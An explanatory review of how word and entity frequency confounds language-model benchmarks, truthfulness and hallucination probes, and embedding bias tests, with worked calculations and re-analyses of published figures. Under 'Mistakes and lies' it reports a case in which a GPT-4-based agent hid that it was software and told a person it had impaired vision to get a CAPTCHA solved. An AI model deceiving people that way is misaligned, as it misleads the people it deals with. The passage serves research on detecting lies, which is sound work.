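If a simple formula that uses only word counts can match a model's score, then the score is no evidence that the model can reason. Jia and colleagues built such a formula for 719 questions from medical licensing exams, each of which describes a patient and offers five possible diagnoses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out five symptoms or other findings from each description. The formula then gave each diagnosis *d* a score:

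score(*d*) = Σ log(*C*(*d*, *xᵢ*) + 0.001) − (*k* − 1) log(*C*(*d*) + 0.001)

*C*(*d*, *xᵢ*) is the number of times the diagnosis appears near finding *xᵢ* in the corpus, *C*(*d*) is the total number of times the diagnosis appears, and *k* is the number of findings. The small constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero. This is a version of naive Bayes, which treats each finding as a separate piece of evidence.

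The second term keeps a disease from ranking first just because it is mentioned often. One question describes a woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and muscles that weaken with exercise. Multiple sclerosis appears near "muscle weakness" about twice as often as polymyositis, but the formula ranks it last because it has nearly a million mentions overall, about 17 times as many as polymyositis. The formula correctly ranks myasthenia gravis first.

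With counts from OLMo 7B's training corpus, the formula got 46.7% of the questions right, and OLMo 7B got 44.1%. With counts from RedPajama, the formula got 44.5% and LLaMA 65B got 47.0%. Random guessing would get 20%.

The models and the formula mostly succeeded on different questions, which suggests that the models weren't doing the same thing as the formula. The formula and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of the questions, compared with the 20.6% expected if their successes had been unrelated. A model that worked by recalling these counts should overlap with the formula far more than that. The result shows that scoring 45% on these questions doesn't require clinical reasoning, but it doesn't show how OLMo chose its answers. A model's score would have to be well above the formula's to be informative, and both of these models are too old and weak to score that high.

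A study of metaphors used the same kind of comparison to question an accepted result. Psychologists and linguists often use a model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to a word in context, to predict how people react to that word. Surprisal from small models matches human judgments better than surprisal from large ones, and some researchers had inferred from this that small models predict language more as humans do.

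*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) compares two predictors of human novelty ratings for 15,155 metaphorical words. The first is surprisal from Pythia, a family of eight open models with saved copies from many points in training. The second is how rare each word is in general English, ignoring its context. Rarity separated the 353 most novel metaphors from the rest with an AUROC of 0.90. Surprisal from the smallest fully trained Pythia model reached 0.83, and larger models did worse.

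Surprisal did match that 0.90 at one point, after only 128 steps of training. But by then a model has learned little except which words are common. Its surprisal had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with rarity in general English and 0.95 with rarity in its own training text.

Momen and Zarrieß's figures also allow a rough estimate of what surprisal adds. A partial correlation estimates how closely two things would be related among items that were alike in a third. For surprisal *s*, novelty *n* and rarity *f*, it is

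*r*(*s*,*n* given *f*) = (*r*ₛₙ − *r*ₛ𝒻 *r*ₙ𝒻) / √((1 − *r*ₛ𝒻²)(1 − *r*ₙ𝒻²))

Rarity has a correlation of 0.66 with novelty. At step 128, surprisal has a correlation of 0.62 with novelty and 0.89 with rarity. By the end of training, these correlations are 0.45 and 0.57. The partial correlation between surprisal and novelty, controlling for rarity, is only about 0.1 at both stages, so the early peak seems to come almost entirely from word frequency.

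### Making the famous answer wrong

Pairs of countries in which the smaller one is mentioned more often can show whether a model judges size by how often it has seen each name. Abdallah and colleagues applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions. They took 12,210 questions from four existing sets and had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, some famous and some obscure. They used page views to assemble several versions of each question with the same right answer but different wrong ones.

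The table gives the average accuracy of 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The last column gives their accuracy after a correction that Abdallah and colleagues designed.

| Version | Wrong options | Accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three chosen at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Popular trap | The three most famous, all more famous than the right answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
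| Reverse | Three less famous than the right answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| None of the above | One very famous and two obscure; "None of the above" is right | 14.5% | 25.9% |

If these models strongly favored famous options, the trap should have lowered their accuracy and the reverse version should have raised it. On average, neither changed accuracy much. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that the most famous wrong options were often irrelevant to the question, and so easier to rule out. That may be true, although GPT-4o rated the more famous options as slightly more plausible. If it is, the trap changed both the fame and the plausibility of the options, so the accuracy scores don't isolate the effect of fame.

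The paper nevertheless reports a large bias, mostly because of how it measures bias. In the trap version, one model chose a highly popular wrong answer 66% of the time. But it was wrong 69% of the time, and every wrong option in the trap is more famous than the right one, so nearly any mistake counts as a popular one. The same problem affects the finding that 99.8% of errors on a subset of questions favored a more famous option. Abdallah and colleagues also point out that 29% of the errors in the trap are on questions that the same model gets right in the reverse version. Since average accuracy is almost the same in the two versions, about as many questions must have gone from right in the trap to wrong in the reverse version.

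Two other results are better evidence that models favor famous entities. On 874 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% in the baseline to 58.7% in the trap and rose to 67.3% in the reverse version. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.8% to 55.4% in the trap and rose to 64.6% in the reverse version. These changes are in the expected directions, and a drop of six or seven points is big enough to reorder a leaderboard. Oddly, these strong models show a drop that the average of 22 weaker models doesn't. The scoring may partly explain this, since the weaker models' answers came from the probabilities of the letters A to D, while the stronger models' answers came from their written replies.

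In the version with "None of the above", all three named options are wrong, so knowing the right answer can't explain a preference among them. The open models chose the famous name 34% of the time and "None of the above" 11% of the time, which leaves 55% for the two obscure names, or about 27% each. By this measure, the bias toward the famous name is real but modest, and the models' failure to reject all three names is a much bigger problem.

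The correction multiplies the probability of each option by a weight that shrinks as the option's popularity grows. A small regression model, fitted on a tenth of the questions, sets the strength of the penalty for each question. In the trap version, where the right answer is always the least famous option, the correction raised average accuracy by 32 points, or by 25 according to another summary in the same paper. But always choosing the least famous option would score 100% there. The seven-point gain in the baseline is more informative, though right answers there are also mostly obscure, and a penalty on fame would help for that reason alone. In the reverse version, where the right answer is the most famous option, the gain was 2.5 points. Warning models in the prompt not to favor well-known options changed accuracy by only a few points, up for some models and down for others.

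### Removing questions that association could answer

Another approach is to remove the suspect questions and see how much of the score remains. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* to test whether models can combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. It could also answer correctly because Johansson and the United States appear together on so many pages, or because the United States is a good guess for almost any question about a country.

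They started with about 100,000 questions and removed every one whose starting point and answer appear together in any document in six public corpora, which total 4.8 billion documents. This left 7,232 questions. They couldn't see the training data of most of the models they tested, but public corpora are a reasonable substitute. Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking trivia questions by number of relevant documents gave much the same order in each of five corpora, with Spearman correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

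To account for guessing, Yang and colleagues also gave each model the question with the name blanked out, and discarded a right answer if the model could produce it without the name. A model's score was the share it got right of the remaining two-step questions for which it knew both single facts.

GPT-4o scored 7.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4%. Averaged over models, scores were about a third of those on an unfiltered set with the same mix of question types. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its steps, so it had the knowledge and could combine it in writing.

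The threefold difference isn't all due to co-occurrence. The filtered test also used more carefully chosen facts and the rule against guessing, which lowers scores because it discards some right answers but no wrong ones. Removing co-occurrences may also have changed which entities were left. A person who never appears in the same document as the answer is probably less famous than one who does, and a model may be less reliable even on the facts it knows about such a person. If so, the filter itself introduced a new effect of frequency.

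The filter also changed the mix of questions. In about 96% of the remaining questions, the intermediate answer is a year, as in the Johansson example. In only 166 is it a country, as when a question asks for the national anthem of the country where someone was born. GPT-4o scored 84.5% on the country questions and 5.7% on the year questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and 6.7%. The overall scores therefore reflect the year questions almost entirely, and on their own they don't show that both models did well on one kind of two-step question even with the obvious shortcuts removed.

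For OLMo 7B, Yang and colleagues could check the training sequences in order. They found 110 two-step questions for which the model answered both single-fact questions correctly at some point in training and didn't appear to be guessing. It answered 13 of the two-step questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of those it had learned the single facts first. None of its training sequences contained both the starting point and the answer, so it can't have learned the association by seeing them together.

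## What honesty probes read in a model's activations

Capability tests grade a model's written answers, but honesty researchers often examine its activations too, because a false answer can sound as plausible as a true one. If activations differ between true and false statements, a probe could flag falsehoods that a reader would miss.

A model's false statement is a mistake if the model never learned the fact or retrieved the wrong one, and a lie if it had the right fact available but stated something else. Researchers have trained many "truthfulness" probes only on mistakes, where familiarity with the entity is most likely to interfere.

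### How researchers train a truth probe

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect statements and label each one true or false. Researchers either write the statements themselves or ask the model questions and grade its answers.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, often used the punctuation mark at the end of the statement, where the models they studied seemed to gather information about the whole sentence.
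3. Find a rule that separates the two sets of activations. One simple rule subtracts the average activations of the false statements from the average activations of the true ones. The result is a direction, **θ**, and the score of a new statement depends on how far its activations lie along it.
4. Test the rule on statements left out of step 3.

The subtraction in step 3 makes it easy to see how familiarity gets into a probe. Suppose, as a simplification, that a statement's activations **x** are a sum of a truth part, a familiarity part and some noise:

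**x** = *t***u** + *f***v** + noise

Here *t* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, *f* is how familiar the model is with the entity, and **u** and **v** are fixed directions. Subtracting the averages gives

**θ** = **u** + (*f*₁ − *f*₀)**v**

where *f*₁ and *f*₀ are the average familiarity of the entities in the true and false statements. If the averages are equal, the familiarity part disappears. If they differ, the probe contains some of both. And if the model has no truth direction at all, so that **u** is zero, the probe consists entirely of familiarity. It will still pass step 4, because the statements left out have the same imbalance as the rest.

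The size of the imbalance depends on step 1. Researchers who write their own statements can put the same city in a true one and a false one, so the city's fame doesn't predict which is true. They can't easily do this when they grade a model's answers instead, because models make most of their mistakes about obscure entities. Researchers usually train probes for hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, on graded answers.

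Using the same names in both groups doesn't remove every effect of frequency, though. "Paris" and "France" appear together far more often than "Paris" and "Peru", so a probe could still succeed by detecting which names often appear together.

### Earlier evidence for a truth direction

By 2023 several teams had trained probes that seemed to detect truth, but critics had found that some failed in basic ways, for example on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark investigated whether such probes detect truth or only something that accompanies it. They gave three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers.

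Marks and Tegmark focused most on the rival explanation that probes detect likely text. Truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that the largest model gave plain statements about cities, and at 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. Adding "not" reverses the relationship, because the model still gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". For the negated statements the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, so a probe that responded only to likelihood would tend to classify them backwards. They also assembled 10,000 texts that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. A probe trained on these texts learns only likelihood, so it is a useful comparison.

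Marks and Tegmark report that probes trained on one set of statements worked on others with different subjects and structures, and that altering the activations made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is good evidence that the probes detected more than how probable the text was. It is weaker evidence that they detected more than familiarity, because Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose statements that the models were very likely to understand, so familiarity probably varied little. They also suggest that mid-sized models may represent something less general than truth, such as a "close association" like that between Beijing and China.

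*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) shows one way that a real truth signal could arise. In the paper's training data, statements tended to appear alongside others with the same truth value, so a model could predict the next text more accurately by tracking whether the text so far was true. A one-layer toy model trained on this data developed a truth direction, but only after it had memorized the individual facts. If large models learn in the same order, a truth direction can help only with facts they have already learned, and a probe tested on obscure people would have to rely on something else.

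### Errors that look like knowledge

Cheang and colleagues grouped a model's errors by how they arise to test what hallucination probes rely on. A model asked where an unknown woman named Brenda Johnston was born may wrongly guess Portland, and it would have guessed much the same for anyone. The same model may wrongly answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has learned to associate him with the city from the many pages that mention both.

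The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts, each asking for someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama got 3,506 right. To sort the rest, they used the fact that models move information from one token to later ones through a mechanism called attention. They blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For probabilities *P* before the block and *Q* after it, with *M* as their average, this is

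JS = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

The measured change is zero if the block has no effect and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The researchers classed an error as associated with the person if its change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from one type of error at a time, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

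| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the final token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which require no access to the model, detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. On associated errors, page views perform no better than chance, and the probes do only somewhat better. The score of 0.69 for the final token suggests that the activations contain some information about correctness that popularity doesn't provide, but not enough for a usable detector. Mistral shows the same pattern, though two of the paper's tables differ by up to 0.08 on some of its figures.

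The results for page views make sense given where each type of answer occurs. Cheang and colleagues split the people into three bands by page views and report these shares for Llama:

| | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Imagine equal numbers of people in these two bands, and a detector that gives 1 to everyone in the highest band and 0 to everyone in the lowest. It gives 1 to 91% of the correct answers (52 out of 57), 27% of the unassociated errors (34 out of 128) and 93% of the associated errors (14 out of 15). The AUROC of a detector with only two scores is

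AUROC = 0.5 + (*p* − *q*)/2

where *p* is the share of correct answers that score 1 and *q* is the share of errors that do. This gives 0.82 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones, which isn't far from what page views achieved. Two bands of popularity are enough to reproduce most of the pattern.

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors in a way that exaggerates the contrast for some detectors. They counted an error as associated if the name affected the model's answer more than it does for the average correct answer, so a probe that responds to the name's influence will struggle with these errors and do well on the others. They acknowledge this for attention, and show that corrupting the activations of the name or of the final token also has similar effects on correct answers and associated errors. The contrast also appears in page views, which weren't used to sort the errors,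 so the definition can't be the only cause.

Measurements of the activations fit the same account. Names produced activations of about the same size in correct answers and associated errors, but in the middle layers they were about 5% smaller in unassociated errors. Later in the model, the activations for unassociated errors resembled one another much more than those for other answers did. Little information had arrived from the name, so the wording shared by all the prompts accounted for more of the activations.

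The researchers also tried to train Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. They paired 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors with refusals and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The retrained model declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type. The model trained on unassociated errors declined 28% of the questions behind associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It had learned to decline when it had little information about the person, so it could not distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

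### How the choice of entities changes the score

A detector's overall AUROC depends on which errors the test contains. AUROC is an average over pairs of a correct answer and an error, so if a share *w* of the errors are unassociated, then

overall AUROC = *w* × (AUROC on unassociated errors) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC on associated errors)

Take a detector that scores 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones, which are round numbers close to those for Llama. In the lowest band of popularity, 94 of every 95 errors are unassociated, and the detector scores

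(94 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.60) / 95 ≈ 0.90

In the highest band, 34 of every 48 errors are unassociated, and the same detector scores

(34 × 0.90 + 14 × 0.60) / 48 ≈ 0.81

Two teams using the same detector on the same model will report different scores if one tests on obscure people (0.90) and the other on celebrities (0.81). A reader who compares the two papers may conclude that the first team built a better detector.

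The real drop would probably be larger, because the calculation assumes that the detector handles each type of error equally well in both bands. The figures near 0.90 come from tests that mix people of all levels of popularity, so many pairs compare a correct answer about a famous person with an error about an obscure one. A test on famous people alone has none of these easy pairs, so the 0.90 would fall too.

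The choice matters because people presumably ask about well-known subjects more often than those subjects appear in a random sample from a database. Associated errors make up about 1% of Llama's errors in the lowest popularity band and 29% in the highest.

### Finding the familiarity signal itself

If a probe can pick up familiarity by accident, researchers should be able to find the signal by looking for it directly. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) tried this with Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable concept.

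The models had to recall facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and the rest were excluded. In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. One unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan". The unknown-entity features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

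When the researchers strengthened an unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model, the model declined almost all of the 100 questions in each category. Strengthening a known-entity feature made it slightly less likely to decline. The unknown-entity feature also weakened attention to the entity's name in the parts of the model that retrieve facts. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that little information flows from the name in unassociated errors.

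Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by the model's answers rather than by popularity. Their study therefore shows that models have a signal for entities they can answer questions about, but it doesn't show that the signal follows training frequency. They also searched for a feature that separates right answers from wrong ones. The best one in an older Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73 and responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information. The test set mixed known and unknown entities, so familiarity could account for part of the AUROC.

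*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) compares a probe with entity popularity, measured by page views. The probe, KEEN, uses the activations at an entity's name to predict what share of questions about the entity a model will answer correctly. It was tested on entities from PopQA, with about five questions for each. Across six models, KEEN's predictions correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for page views.

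This comparison puts page views at a disadvantage. Gottesman and Geva used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and a few celebrities have so many page views that no straight line fits well. In a footnote, they also tried a version of the measure based on logarithms. For the accuracy of biographies written by a model called Vicuna 13B, this raised the correlation for popularity from 0.37 to 0.65, almost level with KEEN's 0.66. They report that KEEN stayed ahead in every other case, but they don't give the figures.

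When Gottesman and Geva trained a Llama 2 model further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, KEEN's scores for those entities rose and its scores for others tended to fall. But KEEN gives each entity a single score, which estimates how much the model knows about it. A truth detector would have to distinguish a right answer about Napoleon from a wrong one, and KEEN can't do that.

### Familiar people, wrong answers

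One way to separate familiarity from truth is to test whether a probe can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones when all the questions are about famous people. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) did this with Bielik, a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test included 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes, and the same numbers of cities, writers and musicians.

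Probes separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 for athletes in every model. They separated famous from obscure real athletes equally well, so they weren't just reacting to odd spelling. The probes worked as well on the smallest model as on the largest. Yet under strict grading, the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest did so for 19. The probes were therefore reading something that a model can have without being able to describe any of these athletes without a mistake.

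Among the famous athletes alone, the results were erratic. For the largest model, a probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but only nine athletes had wrong answers under the more lenient grading used for this test, and Brzezinka had picked the best of some 50 layers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding probe reached 0.71, which was lower than the score of a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels. Brzezinka concludes that the activations reveal familiarity and not reliability, which seems fair, although 42 athletes are too few to rule out a weak signal.

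The same paper credits a different method with detecting wrong answers. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answer changes when someone asks the same question several times. It had AUROCs of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 at separating right from wrong answers in the three larger models. But this test covered all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. If every answer about those 84 counts as wrong, then all the right answers concern famous athletes, and a list of famous names would make a good detector. For the largest model, there are 19 right answers and 107 wrong ones, of which 23 concern famous athletes. The list would score

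0.5 + (1 − 23/107)/2 ≈ 0.89

By the same calculation, it would score 0.84 and 0.86 for the other two models, so it would beat semantic entropy on all three. Semantic entropy may well detect errors about famous athletes, but we can't tell from these figures whether it does.

The Bielik models rarely acted on the familiarity signal. In 2,520 responses about athletes, a third of them about people who don't exist, they declined to answer twice. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4 12B declined many of the same questions.

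### Popularity by degrees

Famous names are easy to tell from invented ones. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether the signal comes in degrees. The larger set built for this test had 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with equal numbers from each tenth of the range of page views on Polish Wikipedia, plus 240 invented names. Because rare names often split into more tokens than common ones, Brzezinka matched the invented names to the real ones on token count so that it could not distinguish the two groups.

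The study covers 12 models from four families. In the largest model of each family, a probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only short letter sequences from the names reached 0.79, so the spelling of the names could explain much, but not all, of this result.

In Bielik, the probe's score also rose with popularity among the real entities, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.35 in the smallest model and 0.57 in the largest. The largest model's accuracy rose too, from 6% for the least-viewed tenth of the entities to 68% for the most-viewed tenth.

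Brzezinka then altered the signal in Gemma-4 12B, the only one of the four largest models that declined to answer. The familiarity direction was the average activation for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Subtracting enough of this direction while the model answered raised its refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model produced fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Random directions of the same size never caused a refusal and mostly turned the output into nonsense.

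Any honesty test that gives credit for "I don't know" is therefore affected by how familiar the test's entities are. The experiment used one model and 42 athletes of each type. Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to estimate it, so the effect on new names could be smaller. Refusals also depend on policy. Gemma-4 declined 52% to 64% of the time when the subject was a real person and 3% when it was a real city, which looks more like caution about biographies than a difference in knowledge.

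### Evidence against a pure frequency account

In Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, the probe could separate real names from invented ones, but the correlation between its score and page views was at most 0.11. This is one of several findings that don't fit the idea that probes simply measure how often a model saw a name.

This could mean that the probe detects something other than frequency in those models, such as whether a name looks real, or that page views on Polish Wikipedia are a poor guide to what those models saw in training. Brzezinka has some evidence for the second explanation. Developers made the PLLuM family of models partly by training existing models further on Polish text. The extra training raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in a model based on Mistral NeMo, and from 0.19 to 0.36 in one based on Llama 3.1. The design of each model stayed the same, so the extra Polish text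 is the likely cause. These results support the idea that the probe detects training frequency, but they are also evidence against using page views to measure it.

The probe's score also helps to predict errors even when page views are already known. Brzezinka compared a statistical model that predicts errors from page views and type of entity with one that also includes the probe's score. Adding the score improved the predictions by more than chance would easily explain for both language models tested, with *p* = 0.013 for the largest Bielik and *p* < 0.001 for the largest Qwen3. The Qwen3 result is based on very little data, since that model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 entities.

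The paper also states that a probe beats popularity at deciding which of Bielik's answers to withhold, with a score of 0.662 against 0.606. The score is an average error rate, so lower is better and these numbers favor popularity. Its results table also gives the probe a different score, 0.701. The comparison can't support the claim until someone resolves these inconsistencies, and the tests with *p*-values are the better evidence.

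Even those tests don't show that the probe detects truth. Controlling for page views removes only part of the effect of training frequency, and the probe may be responding to the rest. A test with real corpus counts would be more convincing. Bielik's activations could also reflect how well the model learned about a particular person, which no count of mentions would capture.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked four models each question three times and sorted the errors by whether the model repeated them, rather than by popularity. They note that detectors based on disagreement between answers are bound to miss repeated errors. But repeated errors were also harder to detect with measures not used in the sorting: their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.29 lower.

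One of their examples suggests that repeated errors can come from a strong association with a type of name, as well as from knowledge of a famous person. Asked three times what sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered baseball each time, but Noto plays football. A model that knows nothing about Noto could still settle on baseball because the name is Japanese. Whether errors repeat also depends on the model. Of 347 questions that two of the models both got wrong, 181 produced repeated errors in the first model and varying errors in the second, and only 17 did the reverse. Popularity can't account for this difference, because an entity is equally popular whichever model answers.

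### Confidence in popular wrong answers

The answer's popularity matters as well as the subject's. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer, popularity as the number of Wikipedia language editions linked to an entity, and the association between subject and answer as the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

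They report that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones or more closely associated with the subject. For ChatGPT, 40% to 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the right answer, depending on the subject area, and 20% to 40% had a closer association. Most wrong answers met at least one of these conditions, but that is weak evidence, because an answer with no systematic bias would have two chances to qualify. The medians are more informative:

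| ChatGPT's wrong answers | Popularity of its answer | Popularity of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 5 | 21 |
| Song performers | 39 | 31.5 |
| Players' birthplaces | 186 | 75 |

The pattern is strong for birthplaces, where the model kept guessing the same large cities. It is slight for songs and reversed for films.

The findings on confidence are more consistent. Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with the association between subject and answer in all six models, with partial correlations of 0.14 to 0.66 after controlling for the popularity of both. For birthplaces, confidence and association were almost unrelated, perhaps because most players and cities rarely appear together. These are correlations in fairly old models, and Ni and colleagues don't claim to have shown a cause. But they help explain why the probability of an answer was useless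 for detecting associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' tests, since a strong association that produces a wrong answer also makes that answer probable.

A tendency to choose famous names doesn't explain every error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests models on questions with two scientists as possible answers, and measures fame by page views, page length and external links. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They may have had enough information about the famous scientist to rule that name out. Abdallah and colleagues explained their results with famous wrong options the same way.

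Popularity can be useful if researchers include it openly. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether a model's answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.84 when its only input was the model's confidence, and 0.88 when they added the association between subject and answer. The second version is clearly not a reading of the model's beliefs, because its inputs include a count of Wikipedia articles. A probe trained on activations may use similar information without anyone noticing.

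### Mistakes and lies

Cheang and colleagues, Brzezinka, and Ni and colleagues all studied models' mistakes in settings with no incentive to deceive, so their results don't show how much training frequency distorts probes for lying.

A model can lie about familiar subjects. Marks and Tegmark cite a case that OpenAI documented in 2023, in which an agent based on GPT-4 tried to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. The agent wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then told the person that it had impaired vision. It had the relevant fact available, so a probe that detects missing knowledge would not be expected to flag the statement. A high AUROC on obscure people's birthdays is therefore not evidence that a probe would detect this kind of lie.

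Frequency could still distort a test of lying, depending on the design. If researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once telling it to answer honestly and once telling it to deceive, each entity appears in both groups, so fame can't distinguish the two groups. The risk arises when the lies and the honest answers concern different entities. To be sure that a false answer is a lie, researchers have to choose facts that the model demonstrably knows, and those are mostly about well-known entities. If the honest answers come from a broader set of questions, the lies will concern more famous entities on average. A probe could then score well by treating familiarity as a sign of deceit, and it would wrongly flag honest answers about celebrities.

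## Re-analyses of bias scores with word frequency added

Researchers who measure social bias ran into the same problem several years earlier, in work on word embeddings. A word embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that software computes for a word from the words near it in a corpus. Words with similar neighbors get similar vectors. In the classic methods, each word has one fixed vector, whereas a language model's activations for a word change with the sentence. These methods are much simpler than today's chat models, but research on them produced one of the clearest cases of a finding that mostly disappeared when researchers controlled for word frequency.

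### The word embedding association test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to measure how quickly people pair concepts, such as flowers with pleasant words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) built a version for embeddings, the word embedding association test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. The WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

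For a word *w*, a set *A* of pleasant words and a set *B* of unpleasant ones, the association score is

*s*(*w*) = mean cos(*w*, *a*) − mean cos(*w*, *b*)

where the means run over the words *a* in *A* and *b* in *B*. The test then compares two groups of target words, *X* and *Y*:

*d* = (mean *s* over *X* − mean *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over all the targets)

Here is a small example with invented numbers:

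| | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| tulip | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| moth | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.158, so *d* is about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2 for two groups of equal size. Researchers test whether chance could explain a result by regrouping the target words at random and counting how often the difference is larger than the original one.

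Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and found every human bias they looked for. Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects (*d* = 1.50), and 32 European American names as more pleasant than 32 African American names (*d* = 1.41).

The researchers had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the corpus, so they deleted the same number of European American names at random. This kept the groups the same size but did not balance how often the names occurred.

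### Tweets and racial animus in 214 cities

Social scientists soon began to use the test to compare places and periods, on the assumption that a higher score means more biased language. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, checked this assumption with 1.12 billion tweets:

1. They matched tweets to US metropolitan areas, removed retweets, and kept the 214 areas with at least 500,000 tweets.
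2. They trained one set of embeddings on about a million tweets, with the same number from each area.
3. For each area, they continued the training on 500,000 local tweets, so that the vectors shifted toward local usage.
4. They ran the test on each area's vectors, using the names and word lists from Caliskan and colleagues. A higher score meant that Black names were closer to unpleasant words, relative to white names. They repeated the sampling and training five times and averaged the scores.
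5. They used linear regression to compare the scores with five measures of racial animus.

Two of the five measures came from visitors to a public IAT website. Implicit bias was their average IAT result, and explicit bias was how much more warmly they said they felt toward white people than Black people. Two more measures, racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action, came from surveys of white residents. The fifth was residential segregation.

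The table gives the regression coefficients. A coefficient of 0.23 means that when an area's embedding score is one standard deviation higher, the outcome is 0.23 standard deviations higher on average.

| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
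| Standard | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Percent Black | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative name frequency | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The standard controls are poverty, population, population density, education, the rural share of households and region. Every coefficient in the first two rows is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The standard controls barely changed the link with implicit bias, so a researcher who stopped there would probably have published it.

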